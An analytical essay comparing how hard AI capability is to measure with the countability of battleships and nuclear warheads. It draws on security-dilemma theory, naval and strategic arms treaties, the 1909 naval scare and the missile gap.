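# The Opacity of AI Capability Compared with Warships and Warheads

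## The security dilemma and the argument about uncountable power

In the study of arms competition, opacity is the degree to which a state cannot judge a rival's strength from what it can observe. Warships seem to have little of it. Before 1914 Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers and, once inspectors had access, warheads. Such forces appear to have countability, meaning that they consist of separate, visible, lasting units whose number is a fair guide to strength. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no obvious unit of that kind. An AI system's abilities depend on how people test and use it, they can grow after release, and the same software can serve a bank or an army.

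One can argue from that difference that rivalry over AI, above all between the United States and China, is more dangerous than rivalry over ships or missiles was. Parts of the argument appear in work published between 2018 and 2026, though they serve different purposes there. The whole argument depends on an older idea, the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). It describes the situation of groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power to protect itself from the others. This makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", so they gather power too, and no group ends up safe. Herz thought the problem was as old as human society and saw the nuclear standoff as its extreme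 form.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the usual modern definition of the security dilemma, which is that many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. A state that builds a navy, for example, alarms other coastal states, whereas a householder who bars the windows does not alarm the neighbours.

Jervis's example is Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the Germans knew the same fleet could seize their colonies and cut off their trade in any dispute. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct.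 Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British tended to overlook the threat their own ships posed, regardless of their intentions.

### Doubt about strength and doubt about intentions

A state can be unsure what a rival is able to do, and it can be unsure what the rival wants to do. Jervis's reasoning shows why the difference matters. It starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters who all stay at their posts eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit the others get nothing. For states, the best outcome is that everyone holds back from arming and the worst is to hold back alone. Put in symbols, a state will hold back if

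p × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that the rival also holds back, G is what the state gains from shared restraint compared with arming alone, and L is the extra harm it suffers if it is the only one to hold back, compared with an ordinary arms competition.

Doubt about a rival's intentions is doubt about p, while doubt about its capability is mostly doubt about L. Jervis describes the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, and supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Two people could have fully agreed about what Moscow wanted and still taken opposite sides. In practice the two doubts are linked, since a rival with hidden strength also has more to gain by attacking.

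Opacity therefore does not by itself make L larger. A state that knows only that its rival has between ten and thirty ships, and plans on twenty, will arm no more than a state that knows the number is twenty. It will arm more only if it plans on thirty, which is worst-case reasoning, or planning against the strongest force a rival might have rather than the most likely one. There can be good grounds for this, for instance if thirty ships would be enough for an invasion and twenty would not, but it needs a separate argument.

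Even when weapons could be counted, governments remained unsure of each other's strength. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, cites the historian Ernest May's view that governments before 1914 judged their adversaries' intentions better than their capabilities. Before the Second World War they judged capabilities somewhat better and intentions worse, but few people expected Germany's fast armoured offensive to defeat France. Jervis concludes that only war can reveal the true military balance.

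### Spiral and deterrence

If a state arms because it is unsure, whether that is a mistake depends on the rival. In the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats and takes the other's defensive response as proof of bad intent, so both go on arming. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, perhaps because they underestimated the aggressor first and offered compromises that looked weak. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models explain war by misperception, but of opposite kinds.

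The two models also lead to opposite advice. Jervis quotes a rule from Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, that anyone in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up arms. Perle's reasoning was that the weapons would be needed if the Soviets were aggressive, and that only money would be lost if they were not. Under the spiral model this rule is a mistake, because the build-up can frighten a peaceful rival into hostility. But Jervis does not think reassurance is always safer. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to the security dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

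Jervis thinks the two models disagree mostly about what particular states want, so knowing how easily one can count their weapons will not settle the dispute. Even a visible series of threats and counter-threats does not prove that either side has misperceived the other. Tension between Japan and the United States, for example, rose throughout the 1930s because Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States to prevent it.

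A state that arms against an unknown AI capability may not be misperceiving anything, since it may be aware that it doesn't know what the capability is. A second set of notes on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and separates them from the tragic kind, which comes from security competition itself. Much of the worry about opacity seems to belong to the tragic kind, which clearing up a misunderstanding would not resolve.

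### Some terms from AI

In AI, a "model" is instead a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Developers produce the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. During training, a computer works through large amounts of data and adjusts the weights bit by bit to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of computing operations this takes.

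Running a model means using its finished weights to produce outputs, which also requires chips. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that can work through a task of many steps with little supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own machines and let outsiders see only the outputs, or nothing at all.

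A battleship can be in only one place at a time, but an AI model's weights are a file, and whoever holds it can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. Two states with one model each might have very unequal forces, so a count of models would be almost useless to a rival.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from opacity to danger goes as follows:

1. Rivals could count ships and warheads, and from the count they learned most of what they needed to know about each other's strength.
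2. Rivals cannot read AI capability in that way.
3. States that cannot read a rival's strength plan for the worst.
4. Planning for the worst sharpens the security dilemma.

The claims about ships and about AI establish only a contrast. The argument depends mostly on the step from ignorance to worst-case planning, which looks like its weakest. Herz did write that insecure groups must prepare for the worst, but he traced this to the lack of a higher authority, which would still be lacking if everyone had perfect figures. If Herz was right, states prepared for the worst even when they could count each other's fleets, so for the argument to hold, opacity must add to that tendency. Doubt can also lead a government to underestimate a rival it cannot measure, and Jervis notes that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war.

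The claim that worst-case planning sharpens the dilemma is plausible wherever a rival can see the resulting build-up and feel threatened by it. How much it sharpens the dilemma also depends on factors such as whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether observers can tell the two apart. Jervis derived four possible worlds from these two questions.

### From Meserole to Rendall

An early version of the worry appeared in November 2018, when Meserole argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that AI brings two kinds of uncertainty. The first is how armies will use it, because it is not a weapon in itself and engineers are building it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems. The second is how powerful it will become. Progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which Meserole thought one could forecast fairly well in the short run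 but not over longer periods.

Meserole argues for something close to the claim that AI capability is hard to read, but does not mention counting or claim that earlier weapons were easier to read. Instead, Meserole holds that major military technologies have compounded the security dilemma ever since the longbow. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but none knew for sure how they would work in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. This is evidence against the idea that a count of older weapons gave rivals most of what they needed. For Meserole, the security dilemma by definition includes uncertain states arming themselves. The article says, without further argument, that it is rational for a state unsure of its rival's intentions and capabilities to stockpile weapons.

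Meserole also saw ways to reduce the doubt. A public demonstration of new equipment, such as a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones, gives rivals some idea of how its owner might use it. Commercial markets reveal something about what AI can do, so Meserole warned that cutting all technology trade between the United States and China would leave each side knowing less about the other. The article recommends export controls on selected hardware and software, with channels for sharing information about the controlled items.

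Three years later, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) used the comparison with ships for a different purpose, to explain why a military's spending on AI is hard to estimate: "Unlike ships or ballistic missiles, AI systems cannot be easily counted." The article still used a rough figure of $5 billion for American AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. The political scientist Michael Wallace had reserved the term "arms race" for military spending that grows by more than 10 percent a year, against a normal 4 to 5 percent, and Scharre concluded that AI did not qualify. The 0.7 percent figure fits Wallace's test only loosely, because it is a share of the budget and the test concerns a rate of growth. The figure is also now six years old.

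Scharre argues that the speed of military AI creates a security dilemma. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other feels pressure to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. The hurry to field new systems may also lead militaries to skimp on testing, as the American military did with the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft. It ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash and killed 19 people. None of this requires opacity, since a state that knew precisely how fast its rival's systems were could feel even more pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) repeats Scharre's case but cautions that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that much depends on whether two states are reacting to each other or merely modernising at the same time.

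By the middle of the decade the discussion had moved on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, debates whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives or in the race to reach it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with intentions, and asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The hardest case is the one in which adversaries are very confident that America will gain such an advantage and use it, because that certainty makes them desperate. If they are unsure, promises of restraint are more likely to keep them from a preventive attack, meaning one made to stop a rival from becoming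 stronger later.

In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finally made the counting claim part of an argument about war, saying that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". It added that existing assessments of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, and cited two critical studies of benchmarks. Those studies support the claim about AI, but the paper took for granted that planes and missiles were easy to count and that the count was worth having.

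Their inference is also some way from worst-case planning. They reason that if nobody can measure AI properly, the two sides will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and might go to war "both believing that they stand good chances of winning". In that scenario, opacity leads to war by allowing both sides to be optimistic. A government planning for the worst would be the least likely to start such a war, though it might well be the first to build more data centres.

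Rendall and colleagues do expect an intense security dilemma, but they attribute it to a separate fear that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could dominate everyone else. They doubt that governments feel this fear strongly yet. Policymakers have no concrete evidence of superintelligence and no experience with it, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues see this complacency as one reason a preventive attack may not happen.

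## What counting ships and warheads tells a rival

Weapons must meet five tests to be countable. They must come in separate units, and a rival must be able to see them. They must also change slowly enough that last year's figure is still roughly right. Both sides must use the same definition of a unit, so that forty on one list means the same as forty on the other. Finally, the total must track fighting power, because otherwise even a perfect count wouldn't show how strong the other side is.

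Battleships, missile launchers and nuclear warheads do not pass these tests equally well.

| Test | Battleships | Missile launchers | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visibility | High | High for silos, lower for launchers on trucks | Almost none once a missile's nose cone covers them |
| Slow change | Years to build one | Years to build a silo | Days to months to load stored warheads onto bombers or submarines |
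| Common standard | By treaty, from 1922 | By treaty, from 1972 | By treaty, from 1991, with rules that changed twice |
| Tracks fighting power | Partly | Badly, once one missile could carry several warheads | Well for total destruction, less well for who gains by striking first |

### Battleships by the ton

A battleship took years to build and then remained visible for decades, so governments could count the ships a rival already had. They could still misjudge how many it would have a few years later, as Britain did in the naval scare of 1909. Ships also varied greatly in strength. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906 outclassed every earlier battleship, so a simple list of ships mixed new ones with older ones that could hardly fight them.

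In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to count tons as well as ships. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of replacement capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore wider than 16 inches. At that maximum size, the limits allowed 15 American ships, 15 British, nine Japanese, five French and five Italian. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in the smaller share because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return.

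A ship's weight depends on what is aboard. An American ship needed fuel to cross the Pacific, while an Italian one could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted towards the measured weight, the American ship would have had less weight left for guns and armour. The negotiators therefore invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and provisions but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in this condition. Under this measure, the American ship would still have been somewhat weaker than the Italian one, but the fight would have been much more even than if fuel had counted.

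Some evasion was legal. The treaty did not count a warship of 10,000 tons or less, with guns no wider than 8 inches, as a capital ship, and it set no limit on how many of these a navy could own, so the powers built cruisers right up to those size limits. It also did not count a ship of 10,000 tons or less as an aircraft carrier, and Japan designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay within that limit. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* of 1930 closed this loophole by redefining a carrier as any ship built to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

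Other evasion was plain cheating, which Naval Gazing describes as extensive. It calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst violation of the tonnage limit. When the powers moved from counting ships to limiting tons, they chose a fairer unit that was harder to check. An observer can count ships from the harbour, but has to estimate their weight from their dimensions or take the builder's word for it.

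### Why SALT counted launchers

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union made the opposite choice. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), they needed a unit that each side could check from outside the other's territory. A State Department history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, describes intensive research into ways of doing this. The two sides settled on "national technical means", chiefly satellites.

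Satellites could detect missile launchers because a silo is a fixed hole in the ground with a heavy door, and a missile submarine has a row of launch tubes and must return to port. Satellites could not show how many spare missiles were in storage or what was under the nose cone of a missile in its silo, so the Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze launchers. Neither side could start new fixed silos after 1 July 1972, which left the Americans with just over 1,050 and the Soviets with about 1,600. Under the protocol in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, a modern submarine missile counted no matter what type of submarine carried it.

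Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. Satellite pictures could still mislead, because a hole for a control post looks much like a hole for a missile from above. The first alleged Soviet breach in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* concerns "special-purpose silos", which were launch control facilities.

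A bigger problem had begun in 1970, when the United States started to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. A side with 1,000 launchers carrying three warheads each would have 600 fewer launchers than a side with 1,600 single-warhead launchers, but 1,400 more warheads. Either side could also keep its number of launchers frozen, as the agreement required, and still multiply its warheads by replacing old missiles with new ones. By the time the two governments signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, each had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

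### From launchers to warheads

START capped warheads, at 6,000 a side, yet neither side actually counted them. Each counted the other's launchers, assumed that every one held a missile, and multiplied by a number that both had agreed for that type of missile:

W = (n₁ × a₁) + (n₂ × a₂) + …

For each type of launcher, the method multiplied the number deployed, which satellites could see, by an "attributed" number of warheads per missile, usually the most anyone had tested on that type.

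The official count could differ from the actual number of weapons. A silo counted as armed until its owner blew it up or dug it out to a set depth, so the count for the United States included 100 empty silos for years. Bombers, however, were undercounted. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry 20. One without them counted as a single warhead, though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

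START set separate, lower limits for warheads on heavy missiles and on mobile missiles, partly because American officials thought those weapons destabilising. It also capped each side's throw-weight, the total load its missiles could carry, at 3,600 metric tons.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but did not define a deployed warhead, so the two sides counted differently. The Americans included bomber weapons stored at the bombers' bases, while the Russians left theirs out because the weapons were not on the aircraft.

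New START, which took effect in 2011, finally counted the warheads on each missile. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each government declared its totals every six months. Ten times a year, each could visit one of the other's bases, receive a list of the warheads on every missile there, and choose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads, but the inspectors had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

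Ten missiles a year is a small sample, and the inspectors never counted the whole force. The idea was to make cheating risky. If a fraction f of a side's missiles carry extra warheads and inspectors check k missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a country put extra warheads on 5 percent of its missiles, ten checks would have about a 40 percent chance of exposing the cheating, and fifty checks, or five years' worth, about a 92 percent chance. This simplifies the process, since inspectors chose a base first and could use a visit to look at bombers instead. But it shows why a declaration backed by a modest number of spot checks could be believable.

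The system worked for some years. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that in 2011 each side carried out all 18 inspections the treaty allowed, including visits to storage and repair sites, and that by some point in 2012 the two had exchanged over 2,300 notifications about their forces.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, because neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day and inspectors would have found none to count. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objects that, under this rule, the treaty might not require any real cut in warheads. The objection has some merit, though both governments at least used the same artificial count.

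### What remains since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of the counting had stopped earlier. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Russia suspended inspections and data exchange in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its data. By January 2025 the State Department (2025) could no longer give totals for Russia's strategic forces.

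American officials, however, judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment came from national technical means, with no inspectors on the ground. Intelligence could still narrow the range, but the resulting estimate was much less definite than an agreed figure.

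No binding limits have replaced the treaty. Russia had offered to respect the old limits informally for a year, but Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

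Satellites can still find silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways, but a rival can no longer learn much about warheads from the images. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, and could realistically add 400 to 500 on its submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Apart from those in some reloaded American silos, the added warheads would go on missiles that are already counted. If both sides also armed their bombers, the two arsenals could nearly double.

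The Federation thinks a maximum build-up is highly unlikely, because it would take money and time and leave commanders with less flexible forces. It still expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case scenarios now that the data have stopped. This forecast comes from an organisation that favours arms control, but the next few years will show whether it is right about weapons that governments used to count.

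### What a correct count leaves out

A government could not have predicted who would win even from a full and honest list of forces. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, complained that most attempts to measure military power were "mere tabulations of forces". He called such tables an evasion of the problem, because power exists only in relation to a particular opponent in a particular place. He wasn't even sure that if A is more powerful than B, and B than C, then A is more powerful than C.

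Distance and supply are a large part of what the tables omit. Marshall describes an attempt to draw lines on a map of Asia showing where the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. The line where the two could supply equal numbers lay well inside the continent, contrary to a common view at the time. A simple comparison of divisions would not have shown this.

Estimates also tended to assume that both sides would use their forces equally well. Marshall's counterexample is 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that roughly matched its own in numbers and equipment.

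The Battle of Jutland, in May 1916, shows the same thing at sea. In the opening phase, six British battlecruisers, with four fast battleships coming up behind, met five German battlecruisers. Within about forty minutes two of the British ships had blown up, and a third British battlecruiser exploded later in the day. About 3,300 men died on the three. Historians still argue over the causes, including thin armour, but many mainly blame the way crews handled ammunition. To fire faster, British crews stacked explosive charges outside the magazines and left open the doors meant to keep a flash fire from spreading. The Germans had nearly lost a ship to a similar fire the year before and had tightened their own practice.

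A count of ships, tons and guns would have shown none of this. Britain itself did not understand the weakness in its ships, so even a German spy with every Admiralty document could have missed it. Jervis had this kind of ignorance in mind when he concluded that only war reveals the true balance.

Ship counts were a poor guide to the battle of Jutland but a decent guide to the naval war. Britain lost more ships and men than Germany in the battle, but it still had much the larger fleet the next morning, and the German navy remained too weak to break the blockade.

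Marshall noticed that military planners also tended to use numbers to copy their opponents, which had little to do with measuring strength. If an opponent bought bombers, they bought bombers, even where air defences might have served them better. Arms control proposals almost always aimed at matching forces too, which Marshall saw partly as fairness and partly as a way to avoid a hard analysis of who would win. Yet even a crude number can make a rivalry more stable if both governments accept it as the measure of who is ahead. AI has no such agreed measure, and this may matter more than the lack of an accurate one.

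### Did treaties make weapons countable?

The end of New START data exchange in 2023 came close to an experiment on whether countability comes from the weapons themselves or from treaties. Launchers stayed fairly visible afterwards but warheads did not, which suggests that it comes from both. The Moscow Treaty also supports this, since the two governments counted similar weapons differently when they had no shared definition.

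Treaties also changed the weapons and how armed forces kept them. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, a silo counted from the time its door was first installed and closed. Each missile had a unique identifier, and one in transit had to reach an approved site within 30 days. Nuclear bombers had to look different from non-nuclear bombers of the same type and, unless both governments agreed otherwise, use different bases. To reuse the chassis of a scrapped mobile launcher, a government had to repaint the surfaces that satellites could see.

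Cause and effect may partly run the other way, with governments signing counting treaties for weapons that are already easy to count. SALT's negotiators chose launchers because satellites could see them, and navies were comparing battle fleets long before 1922. Battleships are large and silos don't move, whether or not there is a treaty. This explanation works much less well for warheads, which are small, easy to move and invisible inside a missile. Governments could count those with confidence only because they had agreed to let each other inspect them.

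Rivals could see ships, and later silos, without the owner's help, but they could count warheads only with that help and for a limited time. Warheads under New START were among the most closely inspected technologies in history, while no treaty covers today's AI. Missile forces before 1972 are therefore a fairer comparison for AI, and American estimates of those forces included the mistaken belief in a missile gap.

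## Worst-case estimates in the 1909 naval scare and the missile gap

In Britain's naval scare of 1909 and the American missile gap of the late 1950s, a government feared a force that its rival turned out not to have. Worst-case reasoning contributed to both scares, but in hindsight it is easy to confuse with exaggeration or error.

Worst-case reasoning is a way of planning that the American defense secretary Robert McNamara defended in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), which held that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. Threat inflation is an estimate or public claim of danger that goes beyond the evidence, whether by error or by design. Either can occur without the other. A minister could honestly say that a rival probably has 100 missiles and still buy enough to face 200, or could announce 200 when the evidence supports 100 and buy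 nothing.

An honest error, by contrast, is an estimate that fitted the evidence available at the time but proved wrong. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never comes, just as fire insurance is reasonable for a house that doesn't burn down.

### When doubt is a reason to arm

A simple rule shows when precaution is worth its price. A government should arm if

p × L > c

where p is now the chance that the rival's force exceeds some dangerous level, L is the loss the government would suffer if it were unprepared, and c is the cost of arming. If arming costs a hundredth of the possible loss, it makes sense whenever p is above 1 percent.

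Suppose analysts estimate that a rival has 100 missiles, with errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Their own country is in danger if the true number is above 140. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10, then 140 is four standard deviations above the mean, p is about 0.003 percent, and there is no case for arming. Now suppose the analysts lose a good source and the standard deviation grows to 40. Their best estimate is still 100, but p is about 16 percent, some 5,000 times higher, and the case for arming is strong. The added uncertainty alone causes this change, without anyone exaggerating or assuming the worst.

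This is probably the best defence of the claim that opacity leads states to arm, but it depends on where the danger level lies. If that level is 90 instead of 140, the same loss of information cuts p from 84 percent to 60 percent, because greater doubt makes it more likely that the rival falls short. A government whose cost of arming was 70 percent of the possible loss would then arm only when it was well informed. If arming cost a hundredth of the loss, it would arm in both cases. Opacity makes a government more likely to arm when its best guess is that it is safe but being wrong would bring a very large loss.

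The rule also treats c as fixed, so, like Perle's advice, it leaves out the danger that the rival will arm in response. A strict worst-case planner also departs from the rule by ignoring p. McNamara's word "plausible" sets an unspecified lower limit on p.

### The scare of 1909

The doubt in 1909 was about how fast Germany would finish its next battleships.

The German navy normally built to a published timetable, and on that basis British officials expected it to have at most 13 dreadnoughts (the new type of battleship and battlecruiser) by spring 1912. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how they came to fear 17 and to think 21 possible.

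Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than a hull, so the output of the Krupp works at Essen limited how fast Germany could build battleships. British naval attachés visited the works and saw it growing. In 1907 one reported that two new workshops were going up, each with a floor of 22,000 square metres. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, thought Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. The Admiralty had just estimated Britain's own maximum at six a year. This caused little alarm at the time, because the ability to build more ships did not prove that Germany planned to build them.

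In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that German yards already had orders for two battleships that were not due until the following April. The British attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed it. So did Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer at the arms firm Vickers, who went to Danzig in February 1909. The Schichau shipyard refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. The yard had launched a small cruiser early and had begun a large battleship on the empty slip. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a year.

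On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told the House of Commons that "we do not know, as we thought we did" how fast Germany was building. According to Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), he reckoned that Britain would have 16 of the new ships in the course of 1911 and that Germany might have 17 by April 1912 if it hurried. He asked for power to order four extra ships, which would bring the British total to 20, saying "We cannot afford to run risks." The Spectator (1909) reported that the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, thought Germany could have 21 by July 1912 and might have 25.

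In terms of the rule, the danger level was about 16 and the old best estimate was 13. The reports from Germany raised the estimate and widened the range around it, and both changes increased p. After months of argument, the cabinet agreed to build eight dreadnoughts, compared with the two it had ordered the year before.

Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

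The reports of early contracts were true. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted in parliament that two shipyards had been promised orders the previous autumn, and said the purpose was to get a better price. McKenna confirmed in April that both ships belonged to the four Germany had already planned for that year (Hansard, 1909). The mistake was to infer that ships begun early would be finished early. Neither entered service ahead of time, and the official German completion date for both was 8 April 1912, three years after the normal contract date (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1910).

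Seligmann thinks the Admiralty misjudged how fast Germany could build because its informants saw excellent yards and workshops but knew much less about the causes of delay. The German navy often changed designs in mid-construction, and the armour makers, who had a monopoly, rarely delivered on time. German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship. There is no reason to think that a longer list of slipways would have helped.

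The British estimates were partly worst-case reasoning. Seligmann finds that the Admiralty always put the worst interpretation on news from Germany, but considers prudence a likelier reason than paranoia. Tirpitz had denied ordering ships early and had then done it, so British officials no longer trusted the assurance that early orders meant nothing. John Fisher, the head of the navy, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Yet on 3 August, according to Hansard, the government said it still accepted in good faith a German declaration that there would be no acceleration, and that Germany would not have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. This may have been diplomatic courtesy. If it was sincere, the government believed the lower figure but prepared for the higher one, which is pure worst-case reasoning. McKenna's 17 looks more like an honest error with a margin added.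 Balfour's 25 is harder to defend, since it assumed four further ships that McKenna told the Commons he did not believe in.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States did not know how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had in place, or where they were.

American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force fell sharply between 1957 and 1961. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) contains a review of them that the intelligence officer Howard Stoertz wrote in November 1968. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 it projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 it estimated that 10 to 25 were then in operation, and it later lowered that estimate too. Day's *Of myths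 and missiles* gives the true figure as four. The first projection counted missiles and the later ones counted launchers, but spare missiles account for very little of the difference.

American analysts knew much more about how the Soviet ICBM performed than about how many had been built or deployed. The Soviet Union had to test the missile by firing it across thousands of kilometres, and the United States could monitor the flights and photograph the test site. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1959), a November estimate published by the Office of the Historian, gives the missile a range of 5,500 nautical miles with a 6,000-pound warhead, and an accuracy such that it would probably land within three to five nautical miles of its target about half the time. Production was harder to observe because it took place indoors, and launch sites could be anywhere in a vast,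 closed country. According to the same estimate, analysts did not know whether series production had begun and had no evidence of any operational launch site.

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimating work, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the analysts stood on "reasonably firm ground" when estimating the ICBM's performance. He added that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but the ICBM was too important for them to stay silent and American defence planners needed figures.

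The analysts therefore worked out how many missiles the Soviet leaders ought to want. In the 1960 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. A force of that size would have needed a crash programme, and the analysts saw no sign of one, so they settled on 140 to 200. They also expected Soviet planners to use "conservative assumptions" about their own missiles, and so to want more of them. The American forecast of Soviet strength thus included Soviet worst-case reasoning, and much of it reflected how vulnerable American forces were.

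The failure to find any launch sites could have been a warning that the estimate was too high. Stoertz records that the analysts decided not to treat missing evidence of deployment as evidence that there was no deployment. They had a good reason, since American spy planes flew only occasionally and could not cover the whole country. But how good the reason was depended on the size of the force in question. Suppose the planes had photographed a tenth of the territory, and the Soviet Union had placed its bases at random. The chance of missing all of n bases would be

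0.9ⁿ

which is 90 percent for one base, about 35 percent for ten, and only half of one percent for fifty. Finding nothing was therefore weak evidence against a small force and much stronger evidence against a large, scattered one. The real bases were not placed at random, and photographs taken in 1959 could not rule out a build-up in 1960. Still, the analysts might have got more out of their empty pictures than they did.

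Day recounts that Air Force analysts, by contrast, argued that large numbers of missiles could be in territory not yet photographed. No picture could prove them wrong until the search was complete. Satellites returned their first useful film in August 1960 and gradually eliminated that argument as they photographed the remaining territory.

By then the error had reached American politics. McNamara, who became defense secretary in January 1961, recalls in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it took three or four weeks to discover that the gap was in America's favor, with roughly 6,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones. The build-up continued anyway. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he deliberately recommended a margin over the best estimate, with forces that would give the United States "substantial military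 superiority" even after a Soviet attack if the most likely estimates proved right. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles underground and 656 launchers on submarines.

Stoertz concluded that the Soviet leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The Americans were right that the Soviet Union could have built many more, but wrong about whether it had chosen to.

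### The opposite error

After 1961 the United States could count Soviet launchers accurately, but its forecasts of future numbers, which had been too high, became too low.

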